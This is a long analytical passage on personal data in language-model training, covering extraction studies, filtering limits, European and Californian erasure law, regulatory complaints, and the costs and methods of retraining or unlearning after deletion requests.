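Before fine-tuning, the model produced correct email addresses for 7.9 per cent of the invented people, and these can only be guesses. Fine-tuning on the conversations doubled the rate. The effect on email addresses grew with the size of the model. With only five candidates allowed, the version with 3 billion weights did slightly worse after fine-tuning, while the version with 7 billion gained 4.8 percentage points and the one with 14 billion gained 13.8.

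Some of the increase could still come from better guessing, because the model may have learned how the researchers' software builds an email address from a name. Testing the fine-tuned model on invented people left out of the training conversations would separate the two effects.

Furukawa and Oprea also ran Presidio over the conversations as a defence. It found every email address, but did badly with locations such as cities and street addresses. It masked 62 per cent of locations, 53 per cent with the correct label, and left 38 per cent in the text. Furukawa and Oprea write that nearly half of the location mentions "remained unmasked", which is true only if a mask with the wrong label counts as a miss. Only 13 per cent of Presidio's date masks covered real personal data. It labelled medication quantities and postcodes as dates, for example.

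The models fine-tuned on masked conversations began to put masks in their own answers. In the medical set, when a task needed personal details, they completed it without leaving a placeholder only 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the models trained on unmasked text.

Furukawa and Oprea show that many locations get past a common filter, and that a model can reveal cities from unfiltered text. They report no reconstruction rate for the models trained on masked text, so how many of the missed locations an attacker could recover is still unmeasured.

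### Guessing from the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues argued in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (January 2026) that most apparent leaks of this kind are guesses. A prompt that contains someone's name and employer often contains most of their email address, and a model can fill in the rest from general knowledge of how people choose addresses.

They measured this with an overlap score:

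overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer / length of the answer

The calculation ignores capitals and punctuation. For an email address, Luo and colleagues score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length. Suppose the prompt is "The email of Marta Lindqvist is" and the answer is marta.lindqvist@gmail.com. The prompt contains all 14 letters of the name and, because of the word "email", four of the five letters in "gmail". The overlap is 18/19, or 0.95, which means that nearly all of the answer was already in the prompt.

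The researchers tested three multilingual models on people's contact details in 32 languages. All three had trained on mC4, a public web corpus, so the researchers could check what was in the training text. They prompted each model with the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, gave these results.

| | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
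| Repeated exactly | 527 (1.08 per cent) | 118 (0.23 per cent) |
| Average overlap for correct answers | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average overlap for wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.18 |

When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, hardly any correct answers were left. Many of the phone numbers came from prompts that had just listed a fax number or an extension with almost the same digits. With only a person's name in the prompt, the model got 0.06 per cent of email addresses right, and more than 80 per cent of those were Gmail addresses.

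However, high overlap does not prove that the model guessed. If Marta's address is her full name at Gmail and the forum printed it under forty messages, the model might well have memorised it, but the low-overlap count would exclude her. Most people choose addresses that resemble their names, so this count misses many of the cases an auditor cares about.

Luo and colleagues have a better argument, based on a comparison with unseen text. Subramani and colleagues had no such comparison. Luo and colleagues collected another 16,826 sets of contact details, made sure that none of the email addresses were in the training text, and ran the same tests. For a given level of overlap, the model was right about equally often whether or not it had trained on the details. This suggests that, for these models, training on a particular address made little difference to the chance of extracting it.

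Some personal data did come out without much help. The largest model repeated an email address from a Belarusian page with an overlap of zero and a phone number from an English page with an overlap of 0.2. When the researchers asked for lists of contact details without giving any names, it produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. They call this negligible because it is less than 0.3 per cent of what the model generated, and many of the addresses were generic ones such as info@. Some of the phone numbers may be chance matches. But 2,074 is a lot of phone numbers, and auditors would have to find out whose they were before dismissing them.

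### Which results hold up

The objection is strongest against tests that put a name in the prompt and have no unseen addresses for comparison. It therefore applies to the 14.0 per cent that Nakka and colleagues obtained from names alone and to the email figures from Subramani and colleagues. Nakka and colleagues did remove some of the easy guesses by allowing only one person per domain. If the model repeated 1.08 per cent of the missed addresses, as Luo and colleagues' largest model did, the estimate for the Pile would fall from about 49,000 to about 2,700, and many of those would be guesses.

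The two figures come from different models and training text, so the lower one does not simply replace the higher. When Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, it repeated 0.95 per cent of the addresses, while Nakka and colleagues got 21.5 per cent from the same model and archive. The choice of addresses and prompts probably explains most of this gap, so an audit result means little unless the developer says how they chose both. In Luo and colleagues' GPT-J test, the overlap also differed less between correct answers (0.77) and wrong ones (0.55).

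Subramani and colleagues' result for IP addresses is harder to explain away, because a person's name doesn't predict their computer's IP address. The prompt may still contain the address, for instance if it is taken from a server log that prints the same address on every line. Luo and colleagues did not test IP addresses.

The extraction results from Lukas and colleagues mostly hold up as evidence of memorisation rather than guessing. The researchers used an empty prompt, which gave the model no cues, and discarded anything that the original GPT-2 could produce. Training with noise also cut the extracted items from 23 per cent to 3 per cent. A model trained with noise can still learn that an email address often consists of a first name and a surname, so noise should not have had this effect if the items had mostly been guesses. The only pattern that looks like guessing is in the Enron emails,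 where the models trained with noise leaked email addresses but no phone numbers.

Furukawa and Oprea's comparison of the same model before and after fine-tuning also answers most of the objection, and Luo and colleagues say that their own study does not cover fine-tuning. The objection does not affect the evidence that models memorise longer passages. Nasr and colleagues counted only matches of at least 50 consecutive tokens, which a model is very unlikely to produce by guessing, and Carlini and colleagues had already compared their results with those of a model trained on different text.

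If a model outputs Marta's email address to a stranger, she gets the unwanted message whether the model memorised the address or guessed it from her name, but the developer's options differ. Neither a better filter nor retraining without her post would prevent a guess, because the model would still have learned how people usually form their addresses. A developer who doesn't test how often the model produces addresses that were absent from its training data may therefore blame the filter for answers that no filter could have prevented.

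## What a deletion request requires once a model is trained

Better detectors would reduce most of the problems described so far, but they would not end deletion requests. A filter runs before training and can use only the text, so it cannot account for facts outside the text that people supply later in their requests.

1. Before training, a filter decides whether to keep a passage. Its only evidence is the passage itself and, at best, the rest of the corpus.
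2. Whether a developer may keep personal data also depends on facts that are not in the corpus at that point. The person may not have objected yet, the information may still be correct, and nobody may know which of several people with the same name it concerns.
3. A filter can therefore find everything in its categories and still keep a passage that the developer will later have to delete.
4. By then the passage has affected the weights, and deleting it from the corpus does not change them.

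### An old newspaper notice

In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company can start out processing accurate information lawfully and lose the right to do so once the information is no longer relevant to its purpose. The case concerned two short notices that the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed in 1998 about a property auction to recover social security debts. The notices named the owner, Mario Costeja González. In 2010 he complained to the Spanish data protection authority that a Google search for his name still brought them up, years after the matter had ended. The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google.

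A notice like this in a crawl contains no email address, phone number or bank account number, so the usual patterns don't match it. The developer could add private people's names to the list, but the filter would then have to distinguish private people from public figures, and a person's status can change. A mayor whose bankruptcy is news today may have left politics by the time she asks for the notice to be removed.

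A developer could anticipate some of this when filtering. The notice has a date, so a filter could drop every debt notice more than five years old. But it could not detect that the debts had been settled unless another page reported it, or which of the people listed in the column objected to being there. Objections are harder to anticipate than outdated reports. Developers replace their models every few years, so a report has limited time to become outdated, but someone can object the day after a model's release.

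This reasoning shows that a deletion request can require the developer to make a decision after training, but not that the weights have to change. If the model trained on the notice once and nobody can extract any of it, the model may contain nothing about the man to delete.

Marta's request is partly about a filtering failure, since a filter that recognised health data would have caught her diagnosis. But she too supplies missing facts by saying that she wrote the post, that she is the librarian in the newspaper, and that she has since taken the post down.

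### When filtering is enough

If Marta writes before training starts, the developer can delete her post from the corpus and put her details on a suppression list, a stored list of people or strings to exclude from later crawls, models or answers. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) encourages developers to leave a reasonable period for such requests between collecting a dataset and training on it. It also suggests an opt-out that people can use without giving a reason. Both measures help only people who know that a crawler has copied their words, and Marta learned of it from a chatbot a year after the model's release.

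The developer may also find that it never trained on the text because a quality filter or a site owner's refusal had already removed the page. It can tell Marta so after checking the final corpus for the two replies that quote her. This requires a record of what went into that corpus, and a copy of the original crawl is not enough.

Sometimes only the next model matters, for example because the developer is about to withdraw the current one. Removing the text before the next training run is then enough, unless that run starts from the old model's weights, as the run for Apertus 1.5 did. Withdrawing a model is also less useful if people have already downloaded it.

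### The right to erasure in Europe

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure if at least one of six grounds applies.

| Ground | How it might arise with training text |
|---|---|
| The company no longer needs the data for its purpose | The developer has finished training but keeps the raw crawl |
| The person withdraws consent, and there is no other legal basis | Rare, because developers who scrape seldom ask for consent |
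| The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue | Someone asks a developer to stop using an old news report about them |
| The company processed the data unlawfully | A post reveals an illness, and none of the exceptions for health data applies |
| Another law requires erasure | A national law orders the deletion of certain records |
| The company collected the data from a child through an online service | A child's conversations with the developer's own chatbot |

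The third ground matters most for scraped text. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. Their interest in using the data must be lawful, they must need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) describe consent as mostly unworkable for scraping because developers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they collect.

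In its Opinion, the EDPB reminded national authorities that anyone whose data a company uses on the basis of legitimate interest may object. The objection must concern the person's particular situation. Marta, for example, could object to the use of the newspaper article that names her because readers can connect it with her illness. The developer must then stop using the article unless it can show compelling reasons that override hers. If it cannot, she is entitled to erasure. The developer may have acted lawfully until she objected, and a filter could not have detected her objection before she made it.

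The developer must erase the data "without undue delay" and tell the person who made the request within a month what it has done. The developer can take two more months if the request is complex or if it has received many requests. Retraining a model like Olmo 3 would take about two months, so the developer would still be training when the first month ended. It could meet the extended deadline if it started promptly, though another request might arrive before training finished.

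Marta may also have to help the developer find her data. The EDPB notes that if a developer doesn't need to identify the people in its corpus for its own work, it need not collect more information just to handle their requests. The right to erasure then applies only if the person supplies enough detail to identify their data. Marta would have to send the developer the thread's address and the name she signed with, giving the company more information about her than it had before.

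Two of Article 17's exceptions could matter here. The first protects freedom of expression and information. A newspaper can often rely on it to keep an old report online. La Vanguardia kept its notices, while Google had to remove its links to them from searches for the man's name. A language model writes new text, as a newspaper does, but it also lets a stranger type in a name and get back facts from many sources, which was what worried the court about search engines. A developer would have a better case for keeping a politician's voting record than a librarian's medical diagnosis.

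The other exception covers scientific research, archives and statistics, but only where erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one post from a corpus of 4.4 billion documents would hardly affect the research. A university group that could not afford a second training run might argue that retraining would seriously impair its work, but that argument concerns the model and doesn't justify keeping the post in the group's files.

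If a company has made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data that the person wants it erased. This could apply to the makers of an open corpus. They can publish a corrected version and a list of removed documents, but they may not know who has downloaded the old one.

### California's rule

California has dealt with trained models more directly. A 2024 amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in formats including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A business covered by the Act therefore cannot argue that information stops being personal merely because it is in a model's weights.

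The right to delete is narrower than in Europe, though. It covers information that the business collected from the consumer, and a crawler collects Marta's post from a forum rather than from her. The Act also excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, or that comes from widely distributed media. If Marta lived in California, the newspaper article would be outside the law, and her signed post on an open forum probably would be too. The right would be much more likely to cover what she had typed into the developer's own chatbot, if the developer had used it for training. The business would have 45 days to respond and could extend that once by another 45.

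### Whether a model contains personal data

European law has no such sentence about AI systems, and regulators there have disagreed. The Hamburg data protection authority's July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, took the view most favourable to developers, that storing a model does not count as processing personal data. A model splits text into fragments called tokens and learns numerical relationships between them. "Marta Lindqvist" might become five tokens, each of which also occurs in other words. The authority argued that neither the tokens nor the numbers contain information about an individual.

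If that is right, Marta has no claim against the weights, but she can still exercise her rights over the corpus and over the inputs and outputs of a chatbot built on the model. The authority also held that developers must follow the law when they train a model, but that a breach during training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

That September the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in December that it does not. Information from the training text may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects and still be recoverable, and information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. The Board therefore wants national authorities to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, given the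 means that someone might reasonably use:

- that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training text from the model;
- that anyone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident.

The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. A web corpus makes this standard hard to meet, because even an audit that extracts nothing can't rule out that the model has memorised thousands of addresses. The Board treats filtering before training, differential privacy and tests against attacks as relevant but not conclusive evidence. It adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. A developer that cannot document its claim may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

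The Board's position is stronger. If a model were exempt because it contains no readable names, a compressed file would be exempt too. A compressed file returns everything in it, while a model returns only a little of its training text, and does so unreliably. That difference is a good reason to test each model, as the Board asks. Hamburg's position is more persuasive about answers that look like leaks but are guesses. Even there the Board takes a broad view, because it includes inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically among the things people might extract. A correct guess at Marta's email address might therefore count against the developer too, although her address was never in the corpus.

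| Position | Is there personal data in the model? | What a deletion request can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg authority | No | The corpus, and the chatbot's inputs and outputs |
| EDPB | It depends on the model | In principle the weights too, unless the developer shows that the model is anonymous |
| California | Yes, if the system can output it | In principle the system, but only for data collected from the person |

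A later judgment complicates the European position. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data in which codes replace people's names can be personal for the company that holds the key but anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. The case was not about AI, but by analogy, a company that downloads a model's weights without the training text might have fewer duties than the developer, who has both. The analogy fails if the model outputs names.

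Even where a model contains personal data, the EDPB did not require developers to use any particular method to remove it. It listed measures that could help a developer show that its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. One is to grant erasure even when none of the six grounds applies. Another is to let people report memorised data along with the prompt that produced it, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and assess whether unlearning would fix it. Unlearning adjusts the model's weights to imitate retraining without the data. The Board also mentions techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training, though these may not succeed. Privacy International, in its August 2024 explainer, had already objected to relying on unlearning while it remained unproven.

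### The Board's draft on web scraping

The EDPB is more specific about filtering in its July 2026 guidelines. It says that before collecting anything, developers should define what data they need, exclude unnecessary kinds, and avoid sites that are used mainly by children or that refuse crawlers. During and after collection, they should use patterns to remove data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers, and replace or anonymise other personal data "where feasible".

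Pattern matching is the only detection technique the Board names here, so a developer could follow this part of the draft and still train on nearly everything in Marta's post except the email address.

The Board says that with current technology, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". It lists this among the main effects of scraping on people to be weighed against the developer's interests. The difficulty of deletion is therefore a reason to be stricter about what goes into the corpus, and developers can't count on it as an excuse for refusing requests.

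The draft goes furthest on health data and other sensitive categories, which companies may process only under specific exceptions. The Board draws on a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that a search engine cannot check every page in advance, and held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to it within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the search engine's duty begins when someone asks it to remove a result. The Board thinks the same reasoning can cover sensitive data that a developer collects by accident despite its filters, but warns against treating this as a general exemption.

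The comparison fits the timing of Marta's request well but the remedy less well. A search engine can remove a link without rebuilding its index. The Board accordingly sets out different measures for the corpus and the model:

- The developer deletes sensitive data from its datasets as soon as it identifies it. If a person's request plausibly indicates that their data is sensitive, the developer deletes that too.
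- During development, it makes the data hard to extract, tests the model against attacks, and adds output filters, which block or edit answers without changing the weights.
- Once the model is in use, it monitors the answers and strengthens the filters if sensitive data appears.
- "In the longer term", it considers unlearning or something equally effective.

In the last item, the Board writes that such methods "should also be considered is necessary", a slip that could mean either that developers should consider them if necessary or that they should consider them necessary. The Board writes more clearly in the next sentence that unlearning may become an alternative to output filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee that specific data is gone. The Board evidently does not think unlearning can guarantee this yet.

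Marta's statement that she has multiple sclerosis would be a plausible indication, so under the draft the developer would have to delete her post from its datasets. It would also have to prevent the existing model from revealing her illness in its answers, but the draft does not require it to retrain the model.

The guidelines are not final. The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026, and in mid-November its website still offered only the first version.

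### Regulators and complaints

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, a voluntary process, separate from complaints and formal inquiries, in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch. When it released the report in September, the Data Protection Commission (2026) said that it had discussed about 180 AI products and services and that most of these discussions had ended in recommendations. It claimed significant improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children, but did not list erasure from trained models among them.

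The Data Protection Commission has more influence before training than after it. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), it reported that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but committed not to after talks with the Commission. People who wrote to the users of those agents would probably never have known that their messages were in a training set, so they would have had little chance to request deletion.

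Complaints about models already in use have moved slowly. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained about OpenAI in April 2024 over a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. The case began in Austria and reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator in January 2025. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025.

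noyb filed another complaint in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot told him, falsely, that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, as Fortune (2025) reported. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. The Irish regulator had taken over by the end of June 2025, and the case was still pending in early 2026.

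The crime ChatGPT attributed to Holmen never happened, so there was presumably no report of it for a filter to remove. The model produced the false personal data when it answered him, after training. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer repeated the story. heise online reported noyb's explanation that the chatbot could now search the web, which would improve the answer without necessarily changing the model.

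### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change the law. On 21 October 2026, its member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules, including the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new article that would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on that basis, but its use for training has been disputed.

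The member states had opposed such an article as recently as April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In *AI* (2026), noyb condemns the change of position as creating "massive loopholes for AI". However, the proposal would keep the right to object and extend it to any use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis. It would also leave the definition of personal data unchanged, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Whether a model contains personal data would therefore remain an open question.

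None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate, so any part of it could still change.

For sensitive data such as Marta's diagnosis, Cornelißen reports a rule close to the Board's draft. Companies could have such data in their training sets only if they had collected it incidentally, and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was not technically possible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Developers and regulators would probably disagree about what "technically possible" means for a trained model, because a developer that still has its corpus can always remove a post and retrain, though retraining costs money.

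## Deleting one person's text and training again

The most reliable way to remove someone's data from a model is to delete their text from the corpus and train a new model on the rest. Researchers call this exact unlearning, a term that also covers retraining only the part of a model that the text affected. Because the new weights are trained without the deleted text, nobody has to work out how that text affected the old ones.

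Training involves chance, so two runs on the same corpus produce different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a deletion as successful if each possible model is exactly as likely as if the data had never been in the corpus. Full retraining meets this definition, but only for the text that the developer has found and deleted.

### Searching for one person

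Marta's rare name makes her an easy case. Suppose instead that the request comes from John Smith, a roofer in the invented town of Halford, who once wrote on a debt-advice forum about losing his van to gambling. The corpus contains twelve documents about him:

- four forum posts signed with his full name, two of which mention Halford;
- two copies of one of the Halford posts on other websites, and a Spanish translation of it;
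- a newspaper report that misspells his name as "Jon Smith, of Halford";
- a trade directory entry for "J. Smith, Halford";
- a post he signed "Smithy72";
- another user's reply about "the roofer who lost his van";
- a question and answer that a language model wrote from one of his posts, without his name, for a later stage of training.

The table shows what four searches might find.

| Search | His documents found, out of 12 | Other people's documents found |
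|---|---|---|
| "John Smith" | 7 | 300,000 |
| "John Smith" with "Halford" | 5 | 60 |
| "John", "Jon" or "J." Smith with "Halford" | 7 | 400 |
| The exact text of the post he sent in | 3 | 0 |

The search for his full name has a recall of 58 per cent and a precision of about 0.002 per cent. All four searches together miss three documents, because those documents contain no form of his name.

Deleting all 300,000 documents would hardly affect the model's general ability, since they would make up less than 0.01 per cent of a corpus like Dolma. But it would remove much of what the next model could learn about the explorer John Smith and every other notable John Smith. A language model could sort through the documents instead. At the speeds reported earlier, one machine would take between five days and four weeks to process 300,000 short documents. But the model couldn't tell who wrote a post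 that gave only a name, so John would have to identify his own posts.

The generated question and answer is harder to trace, because the developer can find it only if they recorded which page each generated item came from. Deleting a page from the main crawl also leaves it in any dataset already built from that crawl, such as a selection of high-quality text for midtraining or a translated version.

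### Near-copies that a search leaves behind

Searching for copies of a post requires a rule for how much of the wording must match. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested different rules by retraining models from scratch. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document. It completed the next 25 tokens exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages and trained a new model on the rest, which still completed about 40 per cent of the passages.

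Near-copies, which exact matching misses, explain most of this. Some of the passages came from a genealogy website that prints the same sentence about every surname, so deleting one family's page leaves the sentence on all the others. Liu and colleagues picked a few of the passages at random, searched the original corpus for similar text, and found near-copies of every one.

They also tried a stricter rule, which deleted any passage that shared five tokens in a row with one of the memorised passages. The retrained model completed only about 1 per cent of the memorised passages, mostly predictable sequences such as counting in Roman numerals. But the filter had deleted 31 per cent of the corpus, or about 10 billion tokens, to remove passages that total fewer than 8 million. Requiring ten tokens in a row would have deleted only 1.6 per cent of the corpus.

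A single person's request would remove far less text than Liu and colleagues did, because they deleted 150,000 passages at once, many of them common phrases. But a rule strict enough to catch every altered quotation of Marta's post would still delete parts of other patients' posts. "I got my MS diagnosis", for example, is at least five tokens long, and other patients will have written it too.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-match experiment on a model with about 1.5 billion weights, trained on 210 billion tokens. They removed 1,000 memorised passages, and the retrained model still completed 74.4 per cent of them. Many were software licences and other standard text that appears across the web in slightly different versions, so these high rates don't apply to a personal post that nobody has copied. They are more relevant to the replies that quote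 Marta, if the patients who wrote them corrected a typo or left out a few words.

A model can also reconstruct a passage from versions that share no long run of words with it. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues took a passage that was not in the model's training data and produced up to 2,000 copies of it, replacing different tokens with random ones in each. A model with only 0.5 billion weights, fine-tuned on copies in which about half the tokens were random, could complete the original. Nobody would write such copies by accident, but Liu and colleagues present the result as a counterexample to Goldfish loss, the method used for Apertus.

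The retrained model may still guess an email address from a name, even if its training text contains no copy of the address. Exact unlearning removes the influence of the deleted text, but it can't guarantee that the model will never output the same words.

### The cost of a queue

Olmo 3's published training cost of $2.75 million works out to $2 per processor-hour, so it covers only computing. Suppose a developer with a model of this size receives 30 valid deletion requests a month.

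| When the developer retrains | Computing cost per year | Longest wait for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| After every request | $990 million | 56 days |
| Once a month | $33 million | about 87 days |
| Twice a year | $5.5 million | about 8 months |
| Once a year | $2.75 million | about 14 months |

Retraining after every request would also require about 55 training runs at once. Monthly batches are much cheaper, because deleting 30 people's text in one run costs no more than deleting one person's. The cost per request falls to about $92,000 with 30 requests a month, and would be about $900 with 3,000. Jang and colleagues argue that each request requires its own retraining, which overstates the cost for a developer who can let requests accumulate.

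Time is the main constraint on batching. A wait of 87 days barely fits within the GDPR's three-month maximum and leaves almost no time to search the corpus or test the new model. Each monthly model's training data would also still include the text of everyone who requested deletion after training began, so nearly two months of requests would be waiting when the model came out.

Small models are much easier to replace. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) report training a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens in three days, using 512 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that costs about $74,000. A developer could therefore retrain every month for less than $900,000 a year, and people who asked for deletion would not wait much longer than a month for a model trained without their text.

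### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper form of exact unlearning called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It has four parts.

1. The developer divides the training data at random into separate portions, called shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between them.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
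4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote.

When someone asks for deletion, the developer finds the shard that contains their data, goes back to the copy of that shard's model saved before the relevant slice, and retrains from there. The models trained on other shards stay as they are. With 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most about a twentieth of the data. Slicing cuts the expected time further, by up to a third, but the developer has to store all the saved copies.

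The savings shrink quickly as deletions accumulate. Let N be the number of documents, S the number of shards and K the number of documents to delete in one batch. The expected number of documents to retrain on, ignoring slices, is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the probability that a given shard contains none of the documents. With 20 shards, the formula gives these results.

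| Documents to delete | Share of the corpus to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent |
| 5 | 23 per cent |
| 20 | 64 per cent |
| 60 | 95 per cent |
| 150 | more than 99.9 per cent |

Marta accounts for five documents, counting the quotations, the newspaper article and the race results separately. Deletion requests from thirty people like her would cover 150 documents, and the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. It could avoid this by putting all the documents about one person in the same shard, but it would then have to search the corpus for every person's documents before training.

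Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than about three deletions per shard. They considered this workable because earlier research had found that requests affect about one data point in a million. At that rate, a corpus the size of Dolma would have 4,400 documents to delete and would need nearly 1,500 shards to stay under the limit. If Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens were split into that many shards, each model would learn from only about 4 billion tokens.

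Training on so little data makes the separate models weak. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, which choose a label for each input, not on models that generate text. With 20 shards, retraining for a batch of deletions was 4.63 times as fast on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photos whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Predicting the next word of any text is harder still. A chatbot built this way would also have to run 20 models for every word.

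Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss of accuracy considerably. But for a language model, the public data is the web crawl, which includes Marta's post. Sharded methods for language models have the same limitation when they cover only the data added during fine-tuning. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024), a survey, describes a version of SISA that trains small added components, called adapters, which increase the model's memory use by only 1 to 5 per cent. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposes training different layers on different slices of data, so that a developer can switch off the affected layers when a request arrives. Either could work well for a company that fine-tunes a model on customers' messages, but neither would remove what the original model learned from the web.

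SISA's guarantee also assumes that people's requests don't depend on the published model. Marta's request does, because she wrote it after reading a chatbot's answer. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that choosing the shards independently of one another can extend deletion guarantees to such requests.

### Models with removable parts

Shi and colleagues' FlexOlmo is a more recent attempt to make parts of a language model removable. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of several smaller networks, called experts. Normally the experts train together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, the developer first trains a public model on web text. Each owner of a private dataset then takes a copy, freezes the existing weights, and trains one new expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model,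 the developer can combine the experts afterwards without pooling the datasets.

To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and the corresponding row of numbers in the router, which takes no further training. An optional step tunes the router on public documents chosen for their similarity to the private ones. A developer that used this step should repeat it after a withdrawal, because the withdrawn data influenced which documents were chosen.

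FlexOlmo's design doesn't seem to reduce performance much, unlike SISA's. The combined model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. A smaller FlexOlmo with four experts scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary mixture of experts using the same amount of computing and 51.5 for one using the same amount of data and about twice the computing. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but left it about as good at unrelated tasks.

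The researchers also tested how much of the private text the model could reproduce. They gave it the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset and allowed ten attempts at each. With the maths expert in place, it closely reproduced 0.7 per cent of them. The public model, which had never trained on the maths dataset, reproduced 0.1 per cent, probably because some continuations are easy to predict.

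FlexOlmo suits a publisher that wants to withdraw its archive, but it is less useful to one person. One of its experts was trained on Reddit posts, and removing that expert would remove everyone's posts. If Marta had posted on Reddit, the developer could delete her post and retrain the expert, probably for less than $10,000 at the same hourly price. But the patients' forum she used is on the open web, so her post would more likely be in the public model. Removing it would mean retraining the public model and then every expert, because each expert was trained to work with the old public model.

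### Email addresses that appear after a deletion

Even when retraining works for the person who asked, it can change what the model reveals about others. Borkar and colleagues tested this with email addresses from the Enron archive. They inserted each address once into a collection of Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the result. They then gave it 25,000 prompts of ten tokens each, taken at random from Common Crawl, and searched the output for the inserted addresses. Before fine-tuning, they had checked that the model produced none of these addresses from the same prompts.

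Borkar and colleagues saved the model after every tenth of training and tested each version. Some addresses appeared in the output only after the model had trained on other, similar text. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it made up as much as a third of the memorisation they found. They also saw it in Llama 3 and Gemma models, and saw less in smaller versions of GPT-2.

To find out why some addresses became extractable late in training, the researchers went back to the version of the model from before this happened, removed text containing matching names from the next batch of training data, and trained it again. Of the 177 addresses that had become extractable late, only 10 still did. An address such as john.mccarthy@gmail.com may therefore become extractable because the model has since seen more Johns and McCarthys. This leaves some room for Luo and colleagues' objection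 that the model is guessing, since a model that has learned more names is also better at combining them.

To study the effect of adding more people's data, Borkar and colleagues next trained ten models, each for three passes over the data, on sets containing 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the addresses. When the software picked each next token at random from the 40 most probable, the model trained on half the addresses produced 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them produced 283. Adding the other 90 per cent also made people in the smallest set more exposed, with up to about 7.5 times as many of their addresses coming out as when the model was trained on that set alone.

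The removal experiment is more relevant to deletion requests. The researchers collected every address the model produced, deleted those addresses from the training data, fine-tuned the original GPT-2-XL again on the remaining data, and repeated the 25,000 prompts. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. They deleted these too and retrained, and more appeared. After the fourth round, no more appeared.

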